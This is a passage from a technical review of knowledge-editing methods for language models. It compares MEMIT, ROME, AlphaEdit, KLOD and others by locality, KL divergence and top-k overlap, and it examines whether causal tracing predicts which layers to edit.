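| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT had the best score on the original prompts, and FT-L, the constrained fine-tuning baseline, had the best score on the new ones. The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because a model tends to repeat a word that has just appeared in the prompt. The gap between the edited and unedited models' scores is therefore a better measure of the edit's effect. On GPT-J, this gap grew from 0.01 on the original prompts to 0.23 on the new ones for MEMIT, from 0.04 to 0.30 for ROME, and only from 0.04 to 0.09 for FT-L.

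This may be because, under the ROME and MEMIT equations, the edited layers return their new values wherever the subject's name appears, and attention can carry this information to the end of the prompt.

FT-L's lead is less impressive than it looks. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that its edits generalise poorly, and a weaker edit has less effect on other prompts.

An edit can also affect prompts that don't mention its subject but share other words with it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that weight edits shift predictions on prompts that share words with the edit but differ in meaning. A locality score can therefore depend on how closely the wording of the test prompts resembles that of the edited prompt.

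### Are the CounterFact+ divergences really that small?

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the unedited and edited distributions on each neighbourhood prompt. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the mean was 0.00000092 on CounterFact and 0.0000099 on CounterFact+. If these values are in nats, they would mean that the edit had almost no effect on the distribution.

The paper's other results rule this out. It also reports the neighbourhood magnitude, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the edit's new answer. On CounterFact+, this difference averaged 0.11 for unedited GPT-J and −0.02 after MEMIT, a shift of 0.13. Pinsker's inequality sets a minimum for the divergence that such a shift requires. If the difference between two probabilities moves by $d$, then

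$$D(P\,\|\,P^*) \ge \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

For $d = 0.13$, the minimum is about 0.008 nats, more than 800 times the reported value. ROME changed the difference by 0.23, which requires at least 0.026 nats, but its reported value is 0.000018 nats.

The reported values therefore can't be the sums over the vocabulary that the paper's formula defines. They make sense as averages over the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div*, a standard function for computing the divergence, divides by the number of elements by default, and its documentation warns that the result isn't the true KL divergence. This setting is a likely cause, though not a confirmed one. Multiplying by 50,000 gives plausible sizes:

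| GPT-J, one edit | Reported, CounterFact | Reported, CounterFact+ | Estimated nats, CounterFact | Estimated nats, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0000032 | 0.0000052 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ROME | 0.0000035 | 0.000018 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| MEMIT | 0.00000092 | 0.0000099 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The methods can still be compared, because every value for a given model has the same divisor. On GPT-J, the divergences confirm the reversal, with MEMIT lowest on the original prompts and FT-L lowest on CounterFact+. They don't confirm it on GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT's divergence on CounterFact+ was slightly below FT-L's, although MEMIT's neighbourhood score was worse.

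The formula for this measure is also worth checking before reuse, because the version printed in the survey by Hsueh and colleagues leaves out the weight $P(w)$ and just adds up the log ratios. That sum counts a word with almost no probability as heavily as the top answer and, unlike a KL divergence, can be negative.

### Objections to reference answers

The January 2026 paper argues that dataset answers are a poor guide to what a model would have said before the edit. The researchers gave 2,000 locality prompts from each dataset to unedited Llama 3 8B and used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each response agreed with the reference answer. They then scored the cases that agreed and those that didn't separately.

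| Unedited Llama 3 8B | Share of prompts | Exact match | Token match (zsRE) or old against new (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, response agrees | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| zsRE, response disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, response agrees | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, response disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

The unedited model disagreed with the reference answer on two thirds of the zsRE prompts, so a wrong answer after editing isn't necessarily damage from the edit. When the model did agree with the reference, it almost never used the same words. For example, the answer "MIT" fails an exact match with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

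The 37.6 percent in the second row points to a different problem. Once teacher forcing has supplied "Massachusetts", the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, so this part of the score can stay high even if the edit has destroyed what the model knew about the subject.

The CounterFact figure of 81.2 percent is weaker evidence for the same objection. One neighbourhood prompt is "François Bayrou, a native". A model could continue it with a town rather than "French" and still give "French" a higher probability than "English" because it has stored information about him. Passing the test would then reflect that information, not the fluency of the answer.

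The paper's last objection is that locality is a matter of degree, while each prompt or answer token can only pass or fail.

### Divergence and top-k overlap at the end of the prompt

The proposed alternative uses no reference answer. It takes the next-token distribution at the last token of the prompt, before and after editing, and computes the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,P^*)$. To provide a percentage as well, the paper adds top-k overlap. If $S_k$ and $S_k^*$ are the sets of the $k$ most likely tokens before and after the edit, then

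$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most likely tokens remain in the top five after the edit, the top-5 overlap is 80 percent. For $k = 1$, the average overlap across many prompts is the share of prompts whose top token is unchanged.

Neither top-$k$ overlap nor divergence can replace the other. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 and an edit swaps those probabilities, the top-1 overlap drops to zero, but the divergence is only 0.00025 nats. If the top token instead falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and all the others grow by the same factor without overtaking it, the overlap is 100 percent for every $k$, but the divergence is 0.55 nats.

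Because the divergence weights each token by its old probability, a word that goes from negligible to likely raises it relatively little. If such a word takes a share $s$ of the probability and the others keep their ratios, the divergence is $-\ln(1-s)$. A divergence of 0.43 nats, MEMIT's average in the opening example, would correspond to a new word with a probability of 35 percent. The 0.43 figure is an average over many prompts, with large shifts on some and small ones on others.

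### Varying λ by a factor of 10,000

The main experiment varies MEMIT's $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the update protects old keys. The researchers made 2,000 edits in one batch for each value. For the protected Wikipedia keys they recorded the average length of $\Delta k$, the change in a layer's output. They then checked which locality scores followed it. The results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact are:

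| λ | Mean change in output, layers 4–8 | Exact match | Old against new | Top token unchanged | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0001 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 0.006 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (standard) | 0.093 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 0.256 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 0.299 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

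The old-against-new score varies by 2.6 points across the table, while the share of unchanged top tokens varies by 25.9 points. Exact match is higher in every edited model than in the unedited one.

The paper also compares how each score ranks the settings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and near 0 if they are unrelated. KL divergence and top-k overlap reach 1.00, while exact match reaches only 0.20. The researchers conclude that reference-based scores are only weakly related to the strength of the protection.

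This conclusion goes too far for the old-against-new score. Its τ is 0.87, and the only pair out of order is the unedited model and the gentlest edit, which differ by 0.4 points. On GPT-2 XL, τ is 0.97. On Qwen2.5 7B, τ is 1.00 and the score drops from 85.8 to 68.5 percent, so the scale isn't saturated there. The score can fairly be criticised for its low resolution on Llama, but not for its ordering. A wider range also doesn't prove that a measure is better, because comparing ranges ignores sampling error.

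The case against token match is much stronger on zsRE. On Llama, the unedited model scores 38.5 percent and every edited model scores higher, up to 43.4 percent at the standard $\lambda$. At that setting, the top token is unchanged on only 43.6 percent of prompts. Token match can't be measuring preservation if the unedited model scores lowest. As with fine-tuning on GPT-J, the edits may have taught the model to answer in the dataset's format. That would also change the first token after an unrelated question, so part of the divergence on zsRE may reflect a change of style rather than a loss of knowledge.

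### Is the protection term a fair yardstick?

MEMIT's algebra doesn't tie the average $\|\Delta k\|$ to the final distribution, although the argument treats it as a sign of how well an edit preserves other behaviour. In the paper's own results, the two are only loosely related. At the standard $\lambda$, the mean change in Llama's layer outputs was a third smaller on zsRE than on CounterFact, but the KL divergence was 50% larger, at 0.66 nats. On Qwen, with $\lambda$ at 1.5 million, the output changes were 0.25 on zsRE and 0.19 on CounterFact, while the divergences were 0.92 and 0.03.

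Within a single model and dataset, lowering $\lambda$ makes the whole update stronger, so any reasonable measure of the amount of change should rise. The perfect correlations on Llama therefore confirm that KL divergence and top-k overlap measure how much the predictions changed, but they don't show that the change was harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the protection term doesn't uniquely determine locality, and present their measures as more informative without calling them definitive.

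The score is also limited because it uses the distribution at the end of the prompt, which covers only the first token of an answer. If the edited model still starts with "Illinois" but no longer continues with "Institute of Technology", the score doesn't reflect the error. Divergences measured at different positions or in different set-ups aren't comparable. AlphaEdit's divergence in this paper is 0.63 nats after one batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits, while Jeong and colleagues measured 4.8 at the answer tokens of unrelated prompts after 3,000 sequential edits.

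### Ten methods after the same 2,000 edits

The researchers then compared ten editing methods. Besides MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, they tested five other locate-then-edit methods, which change how MEMIT finds its targets or restrains its update: RECT, NAMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit and PMET. The other two were WISE, which stores edits in additional parameters, and RLEdit, which trains an auxiliary network to produce the weight changes. The table shows the CounterFact results for Llama 3 8B in order of KL divergence, with the zsRE divergence in the last column.

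| | Reliability | Generalisation | Old against new | Top token unchanged | KL divergence | KL divergence, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 10.5 | 89.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.8 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 0.09 | 1.75 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 79.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 80.2 | 87.8 | 76.8 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
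| EMMET | 99.8 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 1.09 | 2.19 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 92.3 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 51.5 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 5.62 | 3.51 |

AlphaEdit is designed to leave old outputs alone, but surprisingly, its divergence is almost 50 percent higher than MEMIT's, even though their old-against-new scores are within half a point of each other. Its divergence was also higher than MEMIT's on GPT-2 XL and Qwen, on both datasets. This is consistent with the approximate cut-off in AlphaEdit's derivation. The ranking may not hold for long sequences of edits, because the researchers tested only batch edits here. They chose these because sequential editing makes it harder to isolate the effect of $\lambda$.

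Small gaps in the table mean little, because MEMIT's divergence on zsRE is 0.59 in it and 0.66 in the $\lambda$ experiment, apparently with the same settings. So RECT, MEMIT, NAMET and PRUNE are effectively tied.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) uses the same measures for Llama 3 8B. It reports 0.43 nats for MEMIT and 0.62 for AlphaEdit on CounterFact, and 0.62 and 0.93 respectively on zsRE. These figures are almost the same as the earlier ones, although Huang and colleagues sampled 200 requests per dataset instead of 2,000 and added neighbouring facts to each request. Such different set-ups would normally produce different values, so the agreement is hard to count as an independent replication.

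### Do the rankings hold on another dataset?

The researchers argue that a method's tendency to cause side effects should be similar across datasets, so a good score should rank the methods similarly on both datasets. For Llama, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.75 for KL divergence and 0.97 for unchanged top tokens. It was 0.28 for exact match and −0.09 for the other reference-based score. The pattern was similar on GPT-2 XL and Qwen, where the new measures averaged 0.62 and 0.72, and the reference-based ones 0.11 and −0.18.

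Two features of this calculation favour the new measures. The value of −0.09 comes from comparing two different scores, old against new on CounterFact and token match on zsRE. The rankings also include the unedited model, which has zero divergence by definition, so it ranks first on both datasets. Without it, the published scores still give a much higher τ for KL divergence (0.70) than for the reference-based pair (0.07).

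Most of the disagreement comes from zsRE. On CounterFact, the old-against-new score ranks the nine methods other than WISE in the same order as KL divergence, apart from ties. On zsRE, AdaEdit and PMET score highest on token match, even though they change the top token on about 87 percent of prompts. The evidence against token match is therefore strong, but the old-against-new score is still a useful, if coarse, test for one specific error.

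WISE also shows why stable rankings don't prove that a measure is good. By KL divergence, it ranks first on CounterFact and seventh on zsRE, which may reflect a real difference in how it behaves on the two datasets. On CounterFact, its old-against-new score is almost six points below the unedited model's, even though the first-token distribution hardly changed. This may be because the old-against-new test covers every token of the two answers, so it can detect changes that the divergence at the end of the prompt misses.

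### Low divergence and failed edits

An unedited model has a divergence of zero, so an editing method can get close to zero by barely changing the model. On Qwen, WISE had a divergence of 0.04 nats on CounterFact, but it raised reliability only from 13.7 to 13.8 percent. Raising $\lambda$ also weakens the edit, and the $\lambda$ results don't include reliability, so we can't tell how much of the lower divergence came from edits that no longer worked.

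Huang and colleagues' method rejects edit requests that it classifies as too risky, which reduced its divergence on zsRE from 0.24 to 0.15 nats. Rejecting a bad edit can be sensible, but the gain comes from making fewer edits, so it should be reported with a reliability score.

Divergence is most useful for comparing methods that succeed about equally often. On Llama's CounterFact edits, MEMIT is more reliable than AlphaEdit, generalises better and has lower divergence. The choice between EMMET and MEMIT depends on priorities, since EMMET generalises 9.4 points better but its divergence is 0.11 nats higher. Even in these comparisons, divergence counts a change that corrects a mistake or follows from the new fact in the same way as damage. A reference answer can help distinguish them, provided that the answer is right and the model had some chance of giving it.

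None of the ten methods is plain fine-tuning. CounterFact+ includes fine-tuning only as FT-L, which tightly limits weight changes, and only after single edits. Jeong and colleagues later measured the divergence at both prompt and answer positions in models fine-tuned on 3,000 facts.

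## An experiment on the training loss: fine-tuning that preserves the distribution

Jeong and colleagues took LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method that had kept general test scores almost intact, and replaced its loss with a new one, KLOD. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's top prediction stayed the same for 1.9 percent of the answer tokens on unrelated prompts with the original loss, and for 44.8 percent with KLOD. Both runs edited the same matrix and used the same requests, optimiser and number of training passes, so the difference comes from the loss.

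### Three terms in place of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy keeps falling until the target token has all the probability, and it contains no term for the ratios between the other tokens. KLOD uses one term for the edit and two penalties for unwanted change:

$$L_{\text{KLOD}} = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

The edit term is a hinge, meaning a loss that drops to zero once a condition holds. For a target token with probability $p$, it is

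$$L_{\text{odds}} = \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

with the threshold $\alpha$ set to 0.85. For the Louvre prompt, Rome starts at 0.10 and the term at 3.93, which is how far Rome's logit would have to rise if all the other logits stayed the same. Once Rome reaches 0.85, the term no longer contributes to the gradient. Below the threshold, though, it is no gentler than cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the logits has the same direction and is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so the hinge alone would also flatten the ratio of Paris to London.

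$L_{\text{nt}}$ is the KL divergence between the non-target distributions of the original and the edited model, averaged over the answer tokens. It is zero for the ideal Louvre edit and 0.61 nats for the uneven edit that pushes Paris below London. Penalising the divergence between the full distributions would also discourage the edit, because that divergence is 1.15 nats even for the ideal edit.

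$L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the full KL divergence at earlier positions in the prompt, such as where the model predicts the word after "The Louvre". The edit shouldn't change anything there. Both penalties require the original model's probabilities, and computing these raised the time per CounterFact edit on Llama from 0.16 to 0.37 seconds. ROME took 7.68 seconds.

### LocFT-BF's loss of locality

In each model, Jeong and colleagues trained the single matrix that LocFT-BF uses. They used 500 separate zsRE requests to choose $\alpha$ and the two penalty weights, then kept the same values for every model and dataset. Each row below shows the result of 3,000 edits. WikiBigEdit is a dataset of real facts from Wikipedia.

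| | LocFT-BF: generalisation | LocFT-BF: locality | KLOD: generalisation | KLOD: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama | 55.83 | 1.87 | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| CounterFact, Qwen | 55.20 | 8.13 | 68.10 | 29.45 |
| zsRE, Llama | 89.21 | 51.24 | 86.85 | 86.47 |
| zsRE, Qwen | 88.56 | 68.72 | 87.92 | 78.50 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama | 96.21 | 35.22 | 93.11 | 56.30 |

Reliability was above 99 percent in every run. The gap on CounterFact was stable when the researchers repeated training on Llama with three random seeds, and locality averaged 46.5 for KLOD and 1.9 for LocFT-BF. Even with KLOD, more than half of the top predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts changed.

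*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with LoRA. The model learned the CounterFact facts under all six of the selected settings, but none of those settings passed the paper's locality test.

Jeong and colleagues also examined what the changed predictions became in a model trained with only the hinge, whose locality of 2.0 is close to LocFT-BF's. On CounterFact, 98 percent of the predictions on unrelated prompts changed. Of all predictions on these prompts, 19 percent switched to a token from the matching request's new answer and 79 percent changed in some other way. The 79 percent may include new answers from *other* requests, because the count checks only the request to which the test prompt belongs. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one question's answer can make that answer more likely on another question, so these cases would be worth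 counting separately.

In the rerun, LocFT-BF reduced capability far more than Yang and colleagues reported. They reported that Llama's average was 57.3 before 3,000 CounterFact edits and 57.1 afterwards. Jeong and colleagues used the official code and measured a drop from 62.1 to 41.9. The different starting scores suggest different test set-ups, but a different set-up alone would hardly explain a 20-point drop. One possible cause is the end-of-text marker that Yang and colleagues add to every answer. Jeong and colleagues count only 1.3 percent of the CounterFact answers as longer than one token, so they may have trained without the marker. Neither group tested this. If the rerun did differ from the original method, the locality of 1.87 may overstate the damage that LocFT-BF normally does.

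### Which term protects unrelated answers

The researchers trained Llama on the same CounterFact requests with different combinations of the three terms to separate their effects. Reliability stayed above 99 percent with every combination.

| Edit term | Penalty at answer tokens | Penalty at prompt tokens | Generalisation | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | no | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
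| Hinge | none | no | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |
| Cross-entropy | non-target | no | 54.42 | 26.77 | 54.11 |
| Hinge | non-target | no | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| Hinge | full distribution | no | 53.72 | 32.90 | 57.72 |
| Hinge | none | yes | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
| Hinge | non-target | yes | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |

The best evidence that the loss matters comes from adding only the non-target penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, which raises locality by 25 points and lowers generalisation by only 1.4. The hinge makes almost no difference without the penalty, but with it adds another 14.5 points of locality. This is probably because cross-entropy continues to work against the penalty after the edit has succeeded, while the hinge falls to zero.

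Without the non-target penalty, locality is only 9.15, but capability is 60.78, close to the unedited model's 62.11. General test scores can therefore stay almost the same while more than 90 percent of the predictions about neighbouring subjects change. Yang and colleagues had measured capability instead of locality, and capability scores can miss these changes.

On zsRE, the two penalties help about equally. Either one alone raises Llama's locality from 51 to about 82, and both together raise it to 86. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the non-target penalty helps most when the new answer starts with a very low probability, as it usually does in CounterFact. On CounterFact, this penalty added 45.7 points of locality in the quarter of requests with the least likely new answers and 33.3 points in the quarter with the most likely ones. They found no such pattern on zsRE and present these results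 as supporting evidence rather than a causal explanation.

### Is KLOD just a weaker edit?

Weaker edits usually cause fewer side effects, and KLOD generalised 8.5 points worse than LocFT-BF on CounterFact with Llama. The researchers therefore varied the threshold $\alpha$. Many edits failed below 0.4, while most succeeded above 0.5, where higher values improved generalisation but reduced locality. With $\alpha$ set to 1 (in practice, one millionth below it), KLOD scored 62.35 on generalisation, 19.48 on locality and 57.65 on capability. All three scores are higher than LocFT-BF's, so weaker edits can't explain the whole gain. But at this setting locality improves by 18 points instead of 43, and much of the remaining improvement depends on giving up some generalisation.

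The result also holds without teacher forcing. When the models wrote their own answers to 500 rephrased prompts, 61.6 percent were exactly right with KLOD at this threshold and 53.0 percent with LocFT-BF.

The threshold of 0.85 is a minimum, and the trained answers ended up with probabilities far above it. On the edited prompts, KLOD's full divergence was 4.94 nats and its non-target divergence was 0.15, so at least 4.79 nats came from the rise in the target's probability. A rise from almost zero to 0.85 accounts for only 1.9 nats, while 4.79 nats implies that the other tokens kept a geometric mean of less than 1 percent of the probability. Updates for other requests may also have raised the probabilities of the trained answers.

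Jeong and colleagues then increased the number of zsRE edits on Llama to 150,000. KLOD's locality fell from over 85 to about 60, while LocFT-BF's fell to about 30 and UltraEdit's to about 10. KLOD's reliability was still around 90 percent, and it generalised about as well as LocFT-BF, so the comparison is between edits of similar strength. This test is weaker evidence about CounterFact, where locality is harder to preserve. On Qwen, KLOD's CounterFact locality dropped from 44.9 after 500 edits to 29.5 after 3,000.

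### OVERTONE, a loss that stops early

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed an earlier alternative to cross-entropy, OVERTONE, in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*. They observed that a model doesn't need to learn every token of an answer equally. Once "Donald" is in the text, for example, "Trump" is already likely, and further training on it mostly causes overfitting. OVERTONE gives each token its own target distribution and stops training on that token when the model's distribution is close enough to the target.

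In Jeong and colleagues' settings, the target distribution is 10 percent one-hot and 90 percent the model's current distribution, after a filter has removed unlikely tokens. If the new answer isn't the most likely token in this mixture, OVERTONE uses the one-hot target instead. Without the filter, the mixture for the Louvre prompt gives Paris 0.63 and Rome 0.19, so training starts with ordinary cross-entropy. After two steps of length 1 with freely moving logits, Rome is at 0.58 and OVERTONE can switch to the mixture. By then, the ratio of Paris to London has already fallen from 3.5 to 1.7. The mixture doesn't restore this ratio because it uses the current model as its reference instead of the original.

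The filter brings the method even closer to cross-entropy. It removes every token whose logit is more than half a standard deviation below the highest one. Once Rome's logit is above all the others by more than that, Rome is the only token left, so the target is one-hot again and training stops when Rome's probability reaches 0.99.

This may be why OVERTONE did no better than LocFT-BF in the 3,000-edit test, where its locality was 1.83 on CounterFact with Llama and 51.0 on zsRE. Jeong and colleagues wrote their own version of OVERTONE because there was no official code, so a difference in implementation could also explain the result.

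Liu and colleagues had reported much better results for single edits. When they used LoRA to edit Llama 3 8B with zsRE facts, OVERTONE raised locality from 38.9 to 93.1 percent. In a similar test on Llama 2 7B, locality was 30.4 percent with cross-entropy, 41.1 percent with OVERTONE without early stopping, and 87.2 percent with the full method. Early stopping therefore provided most of the benefit. This makes sense when a model trains repeatedly on one fact, but the hinge results show that stopping alone does little when 3,000 facts share a matrix.

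### Divergence on edited and unrelated prompts

Jeong and colleagues measured KL divergence from the original model after the 3,000 CounterFact edits. All values are in nats, and the first three columns are for Llama.

| | Edited prompts, non-target | Unrelated prompts, prompt tokens | Unrelated prompts, answer tokens | Unrelated prompts, answer tokens (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 14.31 | 15.14 | 13.91 | 6.43 |
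| LocFT-BF | 8.97 | 2.48 | 10.14 | 10.75 |
| OVERTONE | 8.68 | 2.38 | 9.73 | 10.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 5.60 | 3.54 | 4.81 | 12.96 |
| UltraEdit | 4.65 | 3.22 | 4.52 | 2.99 |
| KLOD | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.54 |

KLOD's low divergence on the edited prompts is weak evidence, because its loss directly penalises that divergence. The loss did not include the unrelated prompts, so the drop at their answer tokens, from 10.1 nats with LocFT-BF to 1.1 with KLOD, is stronger evidence. By geometric mean, tokens drawn from the original distribution became about three times less likely with KLOD, compared with about 25,000 times with LocFT-BF.

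These prompts still resemble the training data. A CounterFact neighbourhood prompt covers the same relation as its edit request, often in nearly the same words, and KLOD had preserved the alternatives on 3,000 prompts of this kind. The KL results don't include ordinary prose, although KLOD's capability score suggests limited damage there.

The comparison between fine-tuning and localised weight edits is mixed. On Llama, AlphaEdit changed the answer tokens of unrelated prompts about half as much as LocFT-BF did, but it changed the prompt tokens more. Its reliability was only 80 percent, and its capability score was 25.5, compared with 41.9 for LocFT-BF. On Qwen, none of AlphaEdit's edits worked, and its divergence was higher than LocFT-BF's. The test didn't include MEMIT, so these figures can't be used to rank MEMIT against fine-tuning.

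Jeong and colleagues were testing their own method, but their comparison with LocFT-BF is well controlled. Its main weakness is that they kept LocFT-BF's published settings. Yang and colleagues had chosen the edited layers mainly for capability, and Jeong and colleagues report no LocFT-BF run with fewer passes, a lower learning rate or true facts in the training data. Gangadhar and Stratos had already found on GPT-J that adding true facts protects neighbouring facts under ordinary cross-entropy. The loss can cause a large part of the side effects, but changing it is not the only way to reduce them.

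*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which presents a method for editing individual neurons, provides some independent support for a KL penalty. It reports that locality fell significantly without the penalty, but only when the researchers had also switched off another component of the method.

### Why KL values from different papers don't match

Jeong and colleagues report a divergence of 4.81 nats for AlphaEdit on CounterFact with Llama, while *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports 0.63. Jeong and colleagues edited in successive batches of 100 and averaged over all the answer tokens, whereas the other paper used a single batch of edits and measured only the first answer token. The choice of tokens probably matters little on CounterFact, because almost every answer is a single token. It could matter a lot on zsRE, where 77 percent of the new answers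 are longer than one token.

Other papers use different prompts or a different measure. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures KL divergence on random contexts and applies up to 100 cumulative edits. Rizwan and colleagues keep only the 20, 50 or 100 most likely tokens from each model, rescale their probabilities and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. This divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, so even a complete change of distribution would look small next to the values in the table.

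*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text, or 1.1 nats per token at about four bytes per token. This is close to KLOD's 1.13 by coincidence, since KLOD's figure covers only the answer tokens of CounterFact prompts, where the edits were most likely to change the original model's prediction.

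## Experiments on where to edit: layers, neurons and features

KLOD and LocFT-BF train the same matrix and differ only in their loss. Other experiments vary the location of the edit. ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle MLP layers because causal tracing effects are largest there on average. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on individual facts and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and the success of edits there.

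### Causal tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every MLP layer, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They then used ROME to make the same edit at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score for each attempt:

$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p},$$

where $p$ is the new answer's probability before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards. An edit that raises "Rome" from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.78.

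The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so their layer 6 is the layer 5 that ROME edits by default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These two percentages are less informative than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation in edit success to predict at the other layers. The layer's explanatory power probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer.

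A second set of experiments avoids much of this problem. The researchers added four variants of the editing task, for example with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- bring back the answer that the model gives when noise corrupts the subject
- make "Spain" less likely
- make "Spain" more likely
- make the model answer "Spain" even when noise corrupts the subject, as in tracing.

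The experiments tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers on each task. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance in edit success, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The relationship between tracing and edit success was clearest when fine-tuning had to produce the right answer from a corrupted subject, which is the task most like tracing.

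The conclusion also held for zsRE, for GPT-2 XL, and for a different localisation method that sets hidden states to zero. It still held when the researchers replaced the rewrite score with a neighbourhood score, which measures how much the new answer's probability changes on a prompt about a similar subject. Tracing therefore predicted this side effect no better than it predicted success. All the tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

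### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

Meng and colleagues averaged tracing effects and editing success over many facts and found that both were high in roughly the same layers. This can happen even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects in a layer are no easier to edit there. In GPT-J, many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that MEMIT edits, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

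Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough addition by one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters should matter.

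Another possible explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Shi and colleagues had argued more narrowly that tracing follows the old answer while an edit promotes a new one. Their argument can't be the whole explanation, because tracing was also a poor guide to strengthening or erasing the old answer.

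The layer still matters, since it strongly predicted success, but these results mean that researchers have to find a good one by trying several, as Yang and colleagues did in their search over 160 places to fine-tune. Tracing may still help in choosing the token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had tested this for individual facts.

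### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Researchers often edit a suspected location, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the behaviour resides there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) built a case in which this evidence looked strong but was worthless. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. Each head produces its own output vector.

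The experiment started from inference-time intervention, an existing method that trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. As the model writes, the method adds a vector to each chosen head's output, in the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. This worked far better at the chosen heads than at random sets of 16, which seems to show that the chosen heads are special.

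But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. At a head with a poor classifier, the vector may be mostly noise, so the intervention could fail there even if a better vector would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best intervention at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one update to favour true answers over false ones and restricted its output to the selected heads.

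With these optimised edits, the 16 chosen heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training all the heads together. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

A working edit therefore shows that changing that location is sufficient to alter the behaviour, but not that the location is necessary or that the unedited model uses it for that purpose. Wang and Veitch also cite Makelov and colleagues, who found that an intervention on a hidden state can work through a normally dormant pathway.

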